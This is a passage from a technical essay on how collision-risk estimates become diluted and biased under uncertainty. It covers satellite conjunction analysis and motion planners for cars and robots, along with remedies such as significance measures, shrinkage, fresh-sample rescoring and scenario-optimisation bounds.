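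The proof constructs such a statement by drawing a small disc around the true position, so "the true position is outside this disc" is false. The density has a finite maximum, so a small enough disc contains at most 0.1% of the probability in nearly every repetition. The probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 1, so the false statement then gets at least 99.9%.

The theorem proves that badly affected statements exist, but Balch and colleagues stress that analysts still have to check whether their own question involves one. "These satellites will not collide" is badly affected when $S$ is large, because the collision region is then small compared with the uncertainty. Ordinary probability doesn't let an analyst withhold belief from both collision and safety, so an analyst who has no good evidence for a collision has to put the remaining probability on safety.

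### What a minimiser would do with diluted probabilities

These satellite studies mostly assess one encounter at a time. We can infer from the formula that, beyond the peak, a planner that compares several encounters and minimises computed risk tends to favour the most uncertain one.

*Convex Maneuver Planning for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2025) comes close to this situation. Its planner looks for a manoeuvre that brings the collision probability down to a target, and accepts lower values on the grounds that a lower probability is "always preferable". This is sound when every option has the same $S$, because a lower probability then means a wider predicted miss, but it can be wrong when the options differ in $S$.

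Suppose the car at the parked van would pass one person in each manoeuvre. The estimated distance between their centres is 3 metres, and their combined radius is 1 metre. In manoeuvre A, the person is a woman in full view on the pavement, and $S$ is 1 metre. The full integral gives a collision probability of 1.1% at the moment of passing. In manoeuvre B, the person is a man behind the van whom the sensors have detected only briefly.

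| Uncertainty about the man behind the van, $S$ | Computed risk of B | Computed risk of A | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4.1% | 1.1% | A |
| 4 m | 2.3% | 1.1% | A |
| 8 m | 0.7% | 1.1% | B |

The choice changes when $S$ for manoeuvre B passes about 6.5 metres, so a dirty lens could send the car round the van on the side where its view is worse. At $S = 8$ metres, doubling $S$ cuts the computed risk to about a quarter with no change of course. To get the same reduction by steering, the car would have to go from aiming straight at the man's estimated position to passing more than 13 metres from it.

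Forecasts also become less certain further ahead, so a conflict six seconds away can look safer than an identical one two seconds away. In orbit, the computed risk of a typical conjunction starts low about a week ahead, when uncertainty is large. It rises as tracking improves, then usually drops sharply once it is clear that the objects will miss. If a car drives towards a distant conflict because the computed risk is low, the estimate may rise only when the car has less room to brake.

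When uncertainty is large enough, a chance constraint can allow every plan, including one aimed directly at the other road user. If the uncertainty about that road user's position is a circular bell curve with standard deviation $S$, the computed collision probability at any instant cannot exceed $1 - e^{-R^2/2S^2}$, where $R$ is the radius of the collision disc. With the 62.5 cm radius and 5% limit from Mustafa and colleagues' robot, every plan would pass once the standard deviation for a pedestrian's position exceeded 1.95 metres.

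### When the risk really does fall

In some cases a wider spread does make a collision less likely. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites that are certain to collide unless the operator fires a faulty thruster, which pushes one of them in a random direction. A stronger push makes a miss more likely. Unlike poor tracking data, which affect only what the operator knows, the push changes where the satellite goes.

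The same distinction applies to the man behind the van. If he is moving so erratically that he could be anywhere within several metres when the car passes, a risk of 0.7% may be right. Suppose instead that his movements have a spread of only 2 metres and the rest is measurement error. Variances add, so an error of 7.7 metres gives the same total spread of 8 metres. The true risk is then 4.1% if the measured position is correct, and practically zero if he is 10 metres further from the car's path. The formula gives 0.7% in both cases because it averages over all the places he might be. The measurement error is epistemic, and a planner that treats it as real variability computes a lower risk just because the car has measured his position less precisely.

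### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that the average is the right number to act on. According to *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016), Bayes's rule gives the usual collision probability if every relative position was equally likely before the measurement. When that assumption holds, diluted probabilities are calibrated.

If the true miss points of a million conjunctions are spread evenly over a disc with a radius of $1{,}000R$, on average one of them is a collision. With a tracking error of $S = 40R$, the computed probability is only one in 3,200 even when the estimated miss distance is zero. This probability is correct, since about one in 3,200 encounters with that estimate ends in a collision. But it is below NASA's high-risk threshold, so the collision would not have been flagged.

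Both sides can therefore be right about the arithmetic. Balch and colleagues ask how often the method gives warning when a collision is coming, while the Bayesian asks how often a collision follows when the method computes a given probability. Better detection would also require many more manoeuvres. To catch nine collisions in ten with data of this quality, the operator would have to act whenever the estimated distance was below about $86R$, which would mean some 7,400 manoeuvres in the million encounters to prevent, on average, 0.9 collisions.

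Balch and colleagues accept that a Bayesian analysis could control how often satellites collide if its starting assumptions reflected how crowded orbits really are, but they doubt that the information needed for this will be available soon. The writer viking math, who had argued that the theorem was important, agreed with a commenter in an online discussion that its lesson was to be careful and not to abandon ordinary statistics.

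If the computed risks of A and B were each calibrated given everything the car had observed, the planner would be right to choose the lower one, and the optimiser's curse would not arise. But the flat starting assumption describes a street much less well than open space, because road users are not spread evenly over the map. Cars stay in lanes, and pedestrians gather at crossings and step out from between parked vehicles. A bell curve with a spread of 8 metres, centred on a street 10 metres wide, puts more than half of its probability inside the buildings on either side. That probability should be on the street, some of it in the car's path. A planner that relies on the flat assumption will therefore tend to underestimate the risk from people the car has barely seen.

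### Why NASA accepts diluted probabilities

Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019) argue for the programme's practice in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. They agree that a low probability from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. They give the analogy of two cars in a large car park. If we know that the cars are at opposite ends, we can be certain they are not side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are probably not side by side, but only because few pairs of cars are.

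Hejduk and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such a probability like any other when deciding whether to manoeuvre. They think the evidence should have to justify a manoeuvre, because manoeuvres interrupt scientific work and carry their own risks, such as a stuck thruster. They also point out that operators already accept about 95% of potential collisions because they can't predict them. About 500,000 pieces of debris measure at least a centimetre, enough to destroy most spacecraft, but the catalogue at the time covered only about 22,000 objects.

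To estimate the burden of more caution, they examined about 11,000 conjunctions from 2017 and 2018 involving twelve NASA spacecraft, focusing on those with diluted probabilities. One alternative, maximum probability, reduces the uncertainty in the calculation until the computed risk peaks, then uses that peak value. In one archived case this raised the risk from about 7 in 10 million to 4.6 in 10,000. The other is to manoeuvre unless a 95% uncertainty region stays clear of the collision disc, a kind of safety margin that Balch and colleagues favour.

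| Days before closest approach | Ordinary probability above 1 in 10,000 | Maximum probability above 1 in 10,000 | Uncertainty region touches the collision disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 | 33 | 75 | 335 |

Using maximum probability roughly doubled the number of diluted events that required action, and using the uncertainty region multiplied it by six to ten. Hejduk and colleagues considered the larger increase already unsustainable, and thought the doubling would become unsustainable once new radar added many poorly tracked objects to the catalogue. These counts measure the burden of extra manoeuvres but not how many collisions the manoeuvres would have prevented.

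Balch and colleagues reply that this policy tolerates blind risk, because the metric can't distinguish an ambiguous encounter from one known to be safe. They accept that, with current tracking, it may not be possible to keep both collisions and manoeuvres rare.

NASA's reasoning applies poorly to cars. A satellite that does nothing stays on an orbit it needs anyway, and one more poorly tracked object adds little to the risk from untracked debris. A car planner that minimises risk has no default course. It compares options and can steer towards a less certain one. A car can also slow down for a better look, which usually delays it by a few seconds.

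### Measures that do not reward ignorance

Two papers from 2025 replace the collision probability with a measure of whether the data can rule out a collision. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, use a significance probability. When the uncertainty is equal in every direction, it comes from counting how many standard deviations the estimate lies from the nearest position that would be a collision. For an estimate outside the collision disc,

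$$p_{\text{obs}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D-R}{S}\right).$$

A small value means a collision is hard to reconcile with the data. As $S$ grows, the value approaches one half instead of zero.

*Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) calculates how often the measured distance between two objects would be at least as large as the observed one if they were just touching. It develops a proposal that Cunen, Hjort and Schweder made in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, a reply to Balch and colleagues that first appeared in 2020. The table applies both formulas to the earlier case with $D = 5R$.

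| $S/R$ | Collision probability | Significance probability | Confidence in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.0021 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| 3.5 | 0.0147 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.0012 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 160 | 0.00002 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The values in the last two columns rise with uncertainty throughout. A high value means that the data are compatible with a collision. It is not the probability of one, since far fewer than 97% of encounters with $S = 20R$ and this estimate end in a collision. In the van example, a planner that minimised the significance probability would choose manoeuvre A at every level of uncertainty, because the value is 2% for A and 16% to 40% for B.

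Critics of Cunen and colleagues, including Martin, argued that the confidence distribution is also open to false confidence. *Overcoming Dilution* argues in response that a method doesn't need to avoid false confidence in every conceivable statement. If the satellites are going to collide, the confidence distribution assigns at least 99% confidence to "no collision" in at most 1% of repetitions. On the paper's account, this is enough protection for this decision.

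These measures raise many more alarms. Elkantassi and colleagues proved that their measure, the significance probability, is never lower than the usual collision probability. They compared the two on 76,225 NASA records, using the data available about 12 hours before closest approach. With a threshold of one in 10,000 for both, the collision probability flagged 315 encounters, and the significance probability flagged the same 315 and 11,261 others. Raising the significance probability's threshold to 10% reduced its total to 5,246 but left out 79 of the original 315.

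None of the recorded encounters was a collision, so the comparison can't show which measure was right when they disagreed. Elkantassi and colleagues also cite a separate study in which the significance probability better separated simulated collisions from misses. Half the cases in that study were collisions, which favours a measure that detects collisions over one that keeps alarms rare.

### How far road vehicles enter the diluted range

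If a car passes a pedestrian with a metre to spare and their combined radius is 1.25 metres, their centres are 2.25 metres apart. As uncertainty grows, the computed risk at that instant rises, as it should, until the spread reaches about 1.4 metres, and then falls.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) reports the entropy of two prediction models' forecasts, which measures how spread out they are. If each forecast is treated as a circular bell curve, the average entropies on the nuPlan driving data correspond to a spread of about 0.2 metres for forecasts up to 3 seconds ahead. For forecasts up to 8 seconds ahead, the spread is about 1 metre with one model and 2.4 metres with the other. The spread of short forecasts for visible road users is therefore well below the spread at which computed risk peaks for this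 pass, while the spread of long forecasts can reach or exceed it. These are averages over many road users and moments, and the spread for someone partly hidden may be far larger.

Some of the long-range spread is real variability, because the pedestrian may not have decided yet where to walk. To that extent the lower risk is correct. But planners that compute risk separately at each instant can also understate the risk of a near-certain collision. Suppose a man is lying in the lane ahead, and the car's estimate of his position along the lane has a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the car is 5 metres long, the largest collision probability at any single instant is about 20%. At a standard deviation of 20 metres it is about 10%. In both cases, the car will almost certainly hit him if it drives the whole stretch. A planner that takes the largest per-instant value as the trajectory's risk,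 as Mustafa and colleagues do, would compute a lower risk for the less precise detection. Sampling whole futures and counting how many contain a collision avoids this error.

Shah and colleagues also tested how changing the predicted uncertainty affects a planner. They multiplied the predicted covariances (the squared spreads) by factors from a quarter to five before passing them to the planner, then ran the planner in simulated traffic that reacted to the car. The table shows the results with HAICU, the prediction model that also accounts for uncertainty about what kind of object each road user is.

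| Covariance multiplied by | Progress | Time to collision (s) | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 2.27 ± 0.68 | 0.76 ± 0.04 |
| 1/3 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 2.35 ± 0.68 | 0.77 ± 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.60 ± 0.09 | 3.19 ± 0.84 | 0.73 ± 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 1.83 ± 0.72 | 0.64 ± 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.58 ± 0.11 | 2.04 ± 0.69 | 0.64 ± 0.04 |

Smaller covariances let the car make more progress, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the original forecasts were too cautious. Larger covariances lowered the overall score and did not clearly improve time to collision, although wide margins of error make the time-to-collision results hard to interpret. The results followed no clear pattern with Trajectron++, a similar model without the information about object types.

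The experiment measures the drawbacks of caution. It doesn't test for dilution, because this planner never minimises a collision probability. The planner draws a region that contains the other vehicle's centre with a set probability, enlarges it by the size of both vehicles, and keeps the car outside it. The region grows with the covariance, so the planner always leaves more room around a vehicle whose position is less certain. To test for dilution on the road, researchers could have the planner minimise a collision probability instead, scale the covariances in the same way, and record how closely the car passes the road users whose positions are most uncertain. The test would still be needed with well-calibrated predictors, because a forecast's spread can be accurate and still be so wide that more uncertainty lowers the computed collision probability.

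## Checking and correcting the risk estimate of the chosen trajectory

Engineers can check a planner's risk estimates against what happens, but the result depends on which trajectories they include. Estimates that are calibrated over all candidates can still be too low for the ones the planner chooses.

### Calibrated over all candidates, too low for the chosen ones

Suppose that candidate trajectories with an estimated risk of 0.5% have an average true risk of 0.5%. Nine in ten of them are on open streets, where their true risk averages 0.4%. The rest are beside parked vans, where it averages 1.4%. On an open street, many other candidates have lower estimates, so the planner chooses a candidate with a 0.5% estimate only 2% of the time. Beside a van, most estimates are higher, so the planner chooses such a candidate 18% of the time. Among the chosen trajectories with a 0.5% estimate, half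 are therefore beside vans, and the average true risk is 0.9%.

A stronger kind of calibration prevents this. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) considers forecasts that are calibrated as whole distributions, meaning that among all the situations in which a model gives the same forecast, each possible future occurs as often as predicted. If the planner chooses using only the forecast, it makes the same choice in all those situations, so its computed risk is right on average. Engineers can't check this kind of calibration directly, because a driving model hardly ever gives exactly the same forecast twice. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful, since a model that ignores its sensors and always forecasts the overall frequencies of possible futures is calibrated too.

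*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) requires calibration only with respect to the decisions someone might take. It finds that this works as well as calibrating the whole distribution when the decision-maker has a limited number of actions. A planner that chooses among eight candidate paths fits that description better than one that searches a continuum.

Even a small calibration error can reverse a choice between two close estimates. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) points out that some measures of calibration error change only gradually with the predictions, whereas decisions can change abruptly. A predictor can therefore do well on such a measure and still lead to bad decisions. If its error on one such measure is $\epsilon$, further processing of the outputs can reduce the resulting decision loss to the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. An error of 0.0001 could still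 mean a loss of around 0.01.

### A test with chosen and random candidates

In a simulator, engineers can measure the effect of selection directly. For each of many scenes, the planner estimates the risk of $n$ candidates and chooses one. The engineers also pick a candidate $u$ at random from the same list. They simulate both trajectories many times to find their true risks, then average two gaps over all the scenes:

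$$G_{\text{chosen}}(n) = \overline{r_c - \hat r_c}, \qquad G_{\text{random}}(n) = \overline{r_u - \hat r_u}.$$

The gap for random candidates measures the general bias of the estimates, and the difference between that gap and the one for chosen trajectories measures the effect of selection. With one candidate, the gaps are equal. The engineers then repeat the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates from the same generator. If the planner is selecting underestimates, the gap for chosen trajectories grows while the gap for random ones stays the same. For equally safe candidates whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the gap for chosen trajectories would be 0.46 points with 10 candidates and 0.75 with 100. Real candidates share part of their error, so the gap should grow more slowly.

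A longer list may also contain safer trajectories, so a growing gap doesn't by itself mean that the longer list is harmful. The engineers should therefore also record the true risk of the chosen trajectory. They can repeat the test with ten times as many sampled futures per candidate, which will shrink a gap caused by sampling but not one caused by the prediction model. But if no simulated pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the test can't reveal that the model leaves such pedestrians out.

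This test is impractical on public roads. Some of the random candidates would be manoeuvres the planner had rejected as dangerous, and nobody should drive those as a test. Collisions are also too rare to reveal the error without a very large number of manoeuvres. Suppose the estimated risk of the chosen manoeuvres averages one in 100,000 and the true risk is twice that. Over a million manoeuvres, the expected number of collisions would be 20 instead of the estimated 10, and engineers would need all of those manoeuvres to come from the same version of the software.

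Near misses provide more data than collisions alone. *CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels a plan as a collision if it brings the car within a set safety distance of another road user. On the nuScenes recordings, 6% to 8% of cases meet this definition. But near misses are a reliable substitute for collisions only if the same share of them end in a collision for chosen trajectories as for random ones. The planner's search can change that share. For example, a planner that chooses the fast pass at the parked van may have fewer near misses, but a larger share of them would end in a collision.

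### A separate check on the finished plan

CATPlan is a small neural network that estimates whether a finished plan will lead to a collision. Xiong and colleagues attached it to UniAD and VAD, two driving systems that each turn camera images into a single plan. CATPlan takes as input their internal representations of the plan and the surrounding traffic. It is trained on plans these systems produce, so its training data match the plans it has to assess.

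In simulated dangerous scenes, CATPlan's average precision, which measures how well it ranks collisions above safe cases, was 66.7%. The baseline, which compared the plan with the driving system's own forecasts, reached 43.1%. This was no better than random ranking, which would score about 46% because 46% of the test cases were collisions. It was a weak baseline because Xiong and colleagues set the spread of its forecasts by a fixed rule instead of fitting it to data. On the real recordings, CATPlan's average precision was 36.7% with UniAD and 43.2% with VAD. With the alarm set to catch half of the labelled collisions, 31% of alarms were correct for UniAD and 46% for VAD.

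In one simulated scene, UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the car, and CATPlan also missed the danger. A checker that relies on the planner's perception misses what the planner fails to detect. CATPlan performed almost perfectly when its training and test cases came from the same recorded drives, but much worse on new drives. If a planner used CATPlan's score to choose among several plans, it would favour plans that CATPlan wrongly rated as safe.

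### Better-calibrated forecasts of pedestrians

Engineers can also improve calibration earlier, in the prediction model. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, work with models that forecast each pedestrian's position $x$ as a two-dimensional bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If the curve is right, the squared distance

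$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Pedestrians should then end up within one standard deviation of the forecast 39% of the time, within two 86%, and within three 99%. The usual training method rewards a model for giving the recorded position a high probability density, and can produce curves that are too narrow or too wide. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues instead penalise the difference between the observed distribution of $D^2$ and the chi-squared one, and separately penalise errors in the mean.

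They retrained four prediction models on four sets of pedestrian recordings and tested each version with a simulated robot that had to cross the crowd. The table shows the results averaged over the four models. Calibration error is the average difference, over 100 confidence levels, between how often pedestrians should have been inside the forecast region and how often they were.

| Recordings | Robot scenarios | Calibration error, old training | Calibration error, new training | Collision rate, old training | Collision rate, new training |
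|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 44 | 12 points | 9 points | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| HOTEL | 64 | 13 points | 9 points | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| ZARA | 108 | 13 points | 5 points | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| UNIV | 52 | 11 points | 4 points | 21.0% | 14.8% |

Collisions fell most on the two sets of recordings where calibration improved most. The robot reached its goal more often in ten of the 16 combinations of model and recordings, and less often in five. Several of these changes amount to only one or two scenarios. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tuned the training settings for their own method but kept the published settings for the old one. The robot often took longer detours with the new forecasts, so part of the improvement may come from greater caution.

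The robot's limit on collision probability probably contributed little. The planner estimates this probability by multiplying the forecast density at the robot's position by the collision area, much like the satellite approximation, so the estimate suffers from dilution. With the published settings and a circular Gaussian forecast, the limit never requires more than 54 centimetres between the robot's centre and the forecast position, and it requires no separation once the standard deviation exceeds 63 centimetres. A separate rule always requires 80 centimetres. For circular forecasts, the standard deviation therefore affects the plan only through a penalty that rises as the robot gets closer to a pedestrian, with distance measured in standard deviations.

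The calibration figures cover all the forecasts, including those for pedestrians far from the robot's path. A robot that looks for gaps in a crowd will tend to pick gaps that exist only because a forecast was wrong. To check for this, researchers could compute $D^2$ separately for the pedestrians whose forecast positions were closest to the chosen path and compare it with the values for the other pedestrians.

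### Shrinking noisy estimates towards an average

Smith and Winkler's remedy combines each estimate with what is known about similar options. Suppose that the true risks of comparable manoeuvres follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and spread $s$, called the prior, and that candidate $i$'s estimate has a standard error of $\sigma_i$. The best guess at its true risk, called the posterior mean, is

$$\tilde r_i = w_i\,\hat r_i + (1-w_i)\,m, \qquad w_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

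The noisier the estimate, the further this moves it towards the average. At the parked van, suppose that the planner estimates 1.0% for manoeuvre A and 0.6% for B, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points. Comparable manoeuvres have a mean risk of 1.1% and a spread of 0.3 points. Then

$$\tilde r_A = 0.9 \times 1.0\% + 0.1 \times 1.1\% = 1.01\%,$$
$$\tilde r_B = 0.2 \times 0.6\% + 0.8 \times 1.1\% = 1.00\%.$$

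B's estimated risk is now 0.01 percentage points lower than A's, down from 0.4, and the probability that B is the safer manoeuvre is only about 51%. The planner still picks B, but its estimate of B's risk rises from 0.6% to 1.00%. If B's original estimate had been above 0.65%, the planner would have picked A.

If the prior is right, the posterior mean is the average true risk of all the trajectories that would produce this set of estimates. The planner's choice depends only on the estimates, so choosing the lowest posterior mean introduces no bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof and shows that this rule does at least as well on average as picking the best raw estimate. When A's true risk was 1.0% and B's 1.2%, a planner using raw estimates picked B 37% of the time and understated the risk of its chosen trajectory by 0.23 percentage points on average.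 With this prior, it would pick B 23% of the time and understate the risk by about 0.06 points. Some understatement remains because the bias is zero only on average over all the situations the prior describes, and this is one of them.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also warns that the curse returns if the prior is wrong. If the prior's spread were 3 percentage points instead of 0.3, the formula would hardly change the estimates, and B's would be 0.62%. A wrong prior mean can be worse. Suppose that manoeuvres through hidden patches of road have an average risk of 2.0%, but the prior mean of 1.1% comes from manoeuvres in full view. B's posterior mean should then be 1.72%, but the planner computes 1.00%. The prior gets 80% of the weight for B and 10% for A, so an error in it most distorts the estimates for trajectories about which the car has the least information.

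The practical effect of a wrong prior is easier to measure in online product tests, which companies can repeat. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) studies tests at Meta, where a product change is launched if its estimated benefit passes a threshold. In the paper's simulations, shrinkage with a correct prior removed the bias in the estimated benefits of launched changes. The further off the prior mean was, the worse shrinkage did. When large effects were much more common than the prior assumed, shrinkage did worse than the raw estimates.

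In a third simulation, the launch decision also depended on a second measure that the analysis ignored. Shrinkage lost accuracy as the two measures became more closely related, but its estimates remained better than the raw ones. A planner has the same problem if it selects on progress as well as risk, because faster trajectories may be riskier than the prior assumes. Engineers could make the prior's mean depend on speed and visibility.

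Mudd and colleagues propose a hybrid method that shrinks extreme estimates less than ordinary shrinkage does. They compared the two on 167 real tests that Meta had repeated with new participants. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the repeat result by 12%, and the hybrid reduced it by 21%. The prior came from past tests and can't have been exactly right, so an imperfect prior can still help.

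The hybrid suits product tests, where an extreme result may well be a real success. It seems less suitable for a planner, because an extremely low risk estimate from a poor view is the most doubtful kind. If B's estimate were zero, ordinary shrinkage would raise it to 0.88%, but the hybrid would raise it only to 0.58%.

In an earlier paper with the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) explain that a correct prior works for a collection of different changes, each with its own effect, but not when a company tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the favourable results. Similarly, a fleet's risk estimates may be right on average over thousands of streets, even though a car that passes the same van every morning underestimates the risk there whenever it chooses the wide pass.

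### Scoring the winner on fresh futures

A planner can also rescore its chosen trajectory on futures it did not use in the search. These futures did not influence the choice, so the new score is an unbiased estimate of the trajectory's risk under the forecast. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping into the road, the planner found a one-second gap among 30 sampled moments and computed zero risk, although the true risk was 10%. On 30 fresh futures, the same arrival time would score 10% on average.

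This check takes little compute because it involves only one trajectory. Scoring 20 candidates on 100 futures each takes 2,000 collision checks. Testing the chosen trajectory on another 300 futures adds 15% to that number, and would reveal at least one collision 95% of the time if the trajectory's true risk were 1%. If total compute is fixed, the planner has to compare the candidates on fewer futures to make room for the check, so it will choose less well.

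Fresh futures from the same prediction model do nothing about errors in the model.

The check also becomes biased if the planner uses the new scores to choose again. Suppose that all 20 candidates have a true risk of 1% and seven of them score zero in the search. The planner tests these seven on 100 fresh futures each and chooses one that scores zero again. About 96% of the time, at least one of them will, though its true risk is still 1%. The two rounds together are equivalent to a single search with 200 futures for each of the seven. To get an unbiased risk estimate for its final choice, the planner would need a third set of futures.

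*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) makes the same point about choosing a safety margin. Its risk estimates are valid for a margin fixed in advance, but may be too low if someone picks the margin after seeing them. To avoid this, it splits the data, using one half to choose the margin and the other to estimate the risk.

Mustafa and colleagues' robot chooses again, using new scores, when it picks among its three finished plans. With so few plans and an accurate calculation, selection should have little effect if the forecast is right. In simulations with six pedestrians and bell-curve forecasts, Mustafa and colleagues report a highest computed risk of 4.5%, below the 5% limit. But the robot accepts plans using that same calculation, so the figure can't reveal an underestimate. Physical collisions are a more independent check. In the hardest setting,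 with ten pedestrians, collisions occurred in 2% of the robot's 100 runs, compared with 1% for the most cautious planner on its own, a difference too small to interpret.

### A bound that allows for the search

Scenario optimisation takes the search into account from the start. The planner draws $N$ futures and finds the best plan that avoids a collision in all of them. Calafiore, Campi and Garatti developed a bound on the true risk of such a plan, which *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) applies to power systems. If the planner controls $d$ variables and the problem is convex, meaning roughly that any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, then the optimised plan $\tau^*$ satisfies

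$$P\big(r(\tau^*) > \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The probability on the left refers to the random draw of futures. Suppose a car chooses only how much space to leave when passing a cyclist, and takes the smallest distance that is safe in every sampled future. Then $d=1$ and the bound is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With 100 futures, the chance that the true risk exceeds 1% is at most 37%. With 459 futures, it is at most 1%.

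The bound holds for the optimised plan because only a few futures determine that plan. When the planner optimises over $N+1$ futures, at most $d$ of them are support futures, meaning that removing any one of them would change the plan. Suppose the planner instead sets aside one future at random and optimises over the other $N$. The resulting plan can fail on the future set aside only if that future was a support future, which has a probability of at most $d/(N+1)$. The average true risk of a plan optimised over $N$ futures is therefore at most $d/(N+1)$, however extensively the planner searched.

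Planning around pedestrians is usually not convex. A car can pass in front of someone or behind her, but a blend of the two plans may hit her. The example with the one-second gap has only one variable, the arrival time, and uses 30 futures. The convex bound would limit the chance of finding a plan with a 10% risk to at most 4%, but the planner found such a plan 83% of the time.

De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, use a more general version that also covers problems of this kind. It counts the support futures $k$ of the finished plan. With a probability of at least $1-\beta$, the true risk is no higher than

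$$\varepsilon(k) = 1 - \left(\frac{\beta}{N\binom{N}{k}}\right)^{\frac{1}{N-k}}.$$

For the one-second gap, with 30 futures and $\beta = 1\%$, the bound is about 40% even if only two futures determine the plan, so it would not have certified the plan as safe.

De Groot and colleagues' robot plans 4 seconds ahead, 20 times a second, and each sampled future contains the paths of all the pedestrians. To limit the risk of the whole plan to 5%, with $\beta = 1\%$ and up to nine support futures, it needs 1,237 futures. With the same number of futures, a plan with two support futures would have a risk bound of 2.0%. If a plan has more than nine support futures, the robot uses an earlier version from the same search that met the conditions, or slows down if there is none.

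The robot also discards one of the most restrictive futures, so that a single extreme draw doesn't block its way. Discarding it would make an ordinary collision count too low, but this method counts the discarded future as a support future, so the robot has to draw more futures to keep the same guarantee. In a smaller example with a 10% limit, discarding 20 futures raised the number required from 290 to 1,250.

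De Groot and colleagues measured the true risk of each of the robot's plans on 100,000 new futures. Over 100 simulated runs, the scenario planner's highest risk was 1.13% with four pedestrians and 1.28% with eight, about a quarter of the 5% limit. A planner that used bell curves and allowed a 5% risk at each instant reached 12.7% with four pedestrians. When they tightened that planner's limits enough to guarantee a risk of at most 5% over the whole plan with eight pedestrians, its highest risk was 0.16%, and it was significantly slower than the scenario planner.

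For a robot that plans 20 times a second, even a $\beta$ of 1% permits an average of one plan over the limit every five seconds. Tightening $\beta$ to one in a million would increase the number of futures needed only from 1,237 to about 1,450. Lowering the risk limit to one in 100,000, with the same $\beta$ and number of support futures, would take far more, about 16 million futures per plan.

The bound holds for a forecast of any shape, but only if the futures are independent draws from it, as Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) specify for *Scen-Opt*, a software tool for convex scenario problems. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to the hand-picked futures in Sharma and Singh's planner or the deliberately dangerous ones in Nishimura and colleagues' method.

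In their simulations, de Groot and colleagues had the planner draw its futures from the same distribution that governed the pedestrians. They note that when the distribution comes from a prediction model, the guarantee holds only relative to that model. *Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2021) gives the same warning about an earlier version of the planner. If the model omits the person behind the van, so do all 1,237 futures, and the robot can certify a plan that would hit her.

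## Planning that penalises its own uncertainty

A guarantee that depends on a model is worth least where the model is poor. If a planner has some measure of how reliable each risk estimate is, it can count doubt against a trajectory. In the common form of uncertainty-aware planning, the planner chooses the trajectory that minimises

$$\hat r(\tau) + \kappa\,u(\tau),$$

where $u(\tau)$ measures the doubt about the estimate, usually as a standard deviation, and the multiple $\kappa$ sets how heavily that doubt counts. The uncertainty term in Henaff and colleagues' highway experiment was a penalty of this kind.

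### How the penalty changes the choice

Suppose the estimates at the parked van are the same as in the shrinkage example: 1.0% for manoeuvre A and 0.6% for B, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points. With $\kappa = 1$, A scores 1.1% and B scores 1.2%, so the planner chooses A even though B has the lower estimate. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the scores are 1.05% and 0.9%, so it chooses B. The planner switches from B to A as $\kappa$ rises above 0.8.

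A larger multiple makes the planner reject more of the dangerous passes through the hidden patch of road, but also more of the safe ones. The table compares two streets, with the same standard errors as before. A's true risk is 1.0% on both, while B's is 1.2% on one and 0.5% on the other.

| Multiple $\kappa$ | Planner chooses B when B's true risk is 1.2% | Planner chooses B when B's true risk is 0.5% |
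|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 66% |
| 1 | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 21% |

If the two streets were equally common, a penalty with $\kappa = 2$ would raise the average true risk from 0.84% to 0.95%. A planner with a correct prior could shrink its estimates instead and would not need a penalty. The penalty is useful when nobody can supply a reliable prior, and more so when the search is wide. In the earlier example with ten versions of B, at least one beat A in 99% of planning cycles. With a penalty, this falls to about 73% for $\kappa = 1$ and 21% for $\kappa = 2$.

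If $u$ is accurate, the penalty also limits how much harm the search can do. Suppose that no estimate is off by more than $\kappa u$ in either direction. Then for the chosen trajectory $c$ and any other candidate $i$,

$$r_c \;\le\; \hat r_c + \kappa u_c \;\le\; \hat r_i + \kappa u_i \;\le\; r_i + 2\kappa u_i.$$

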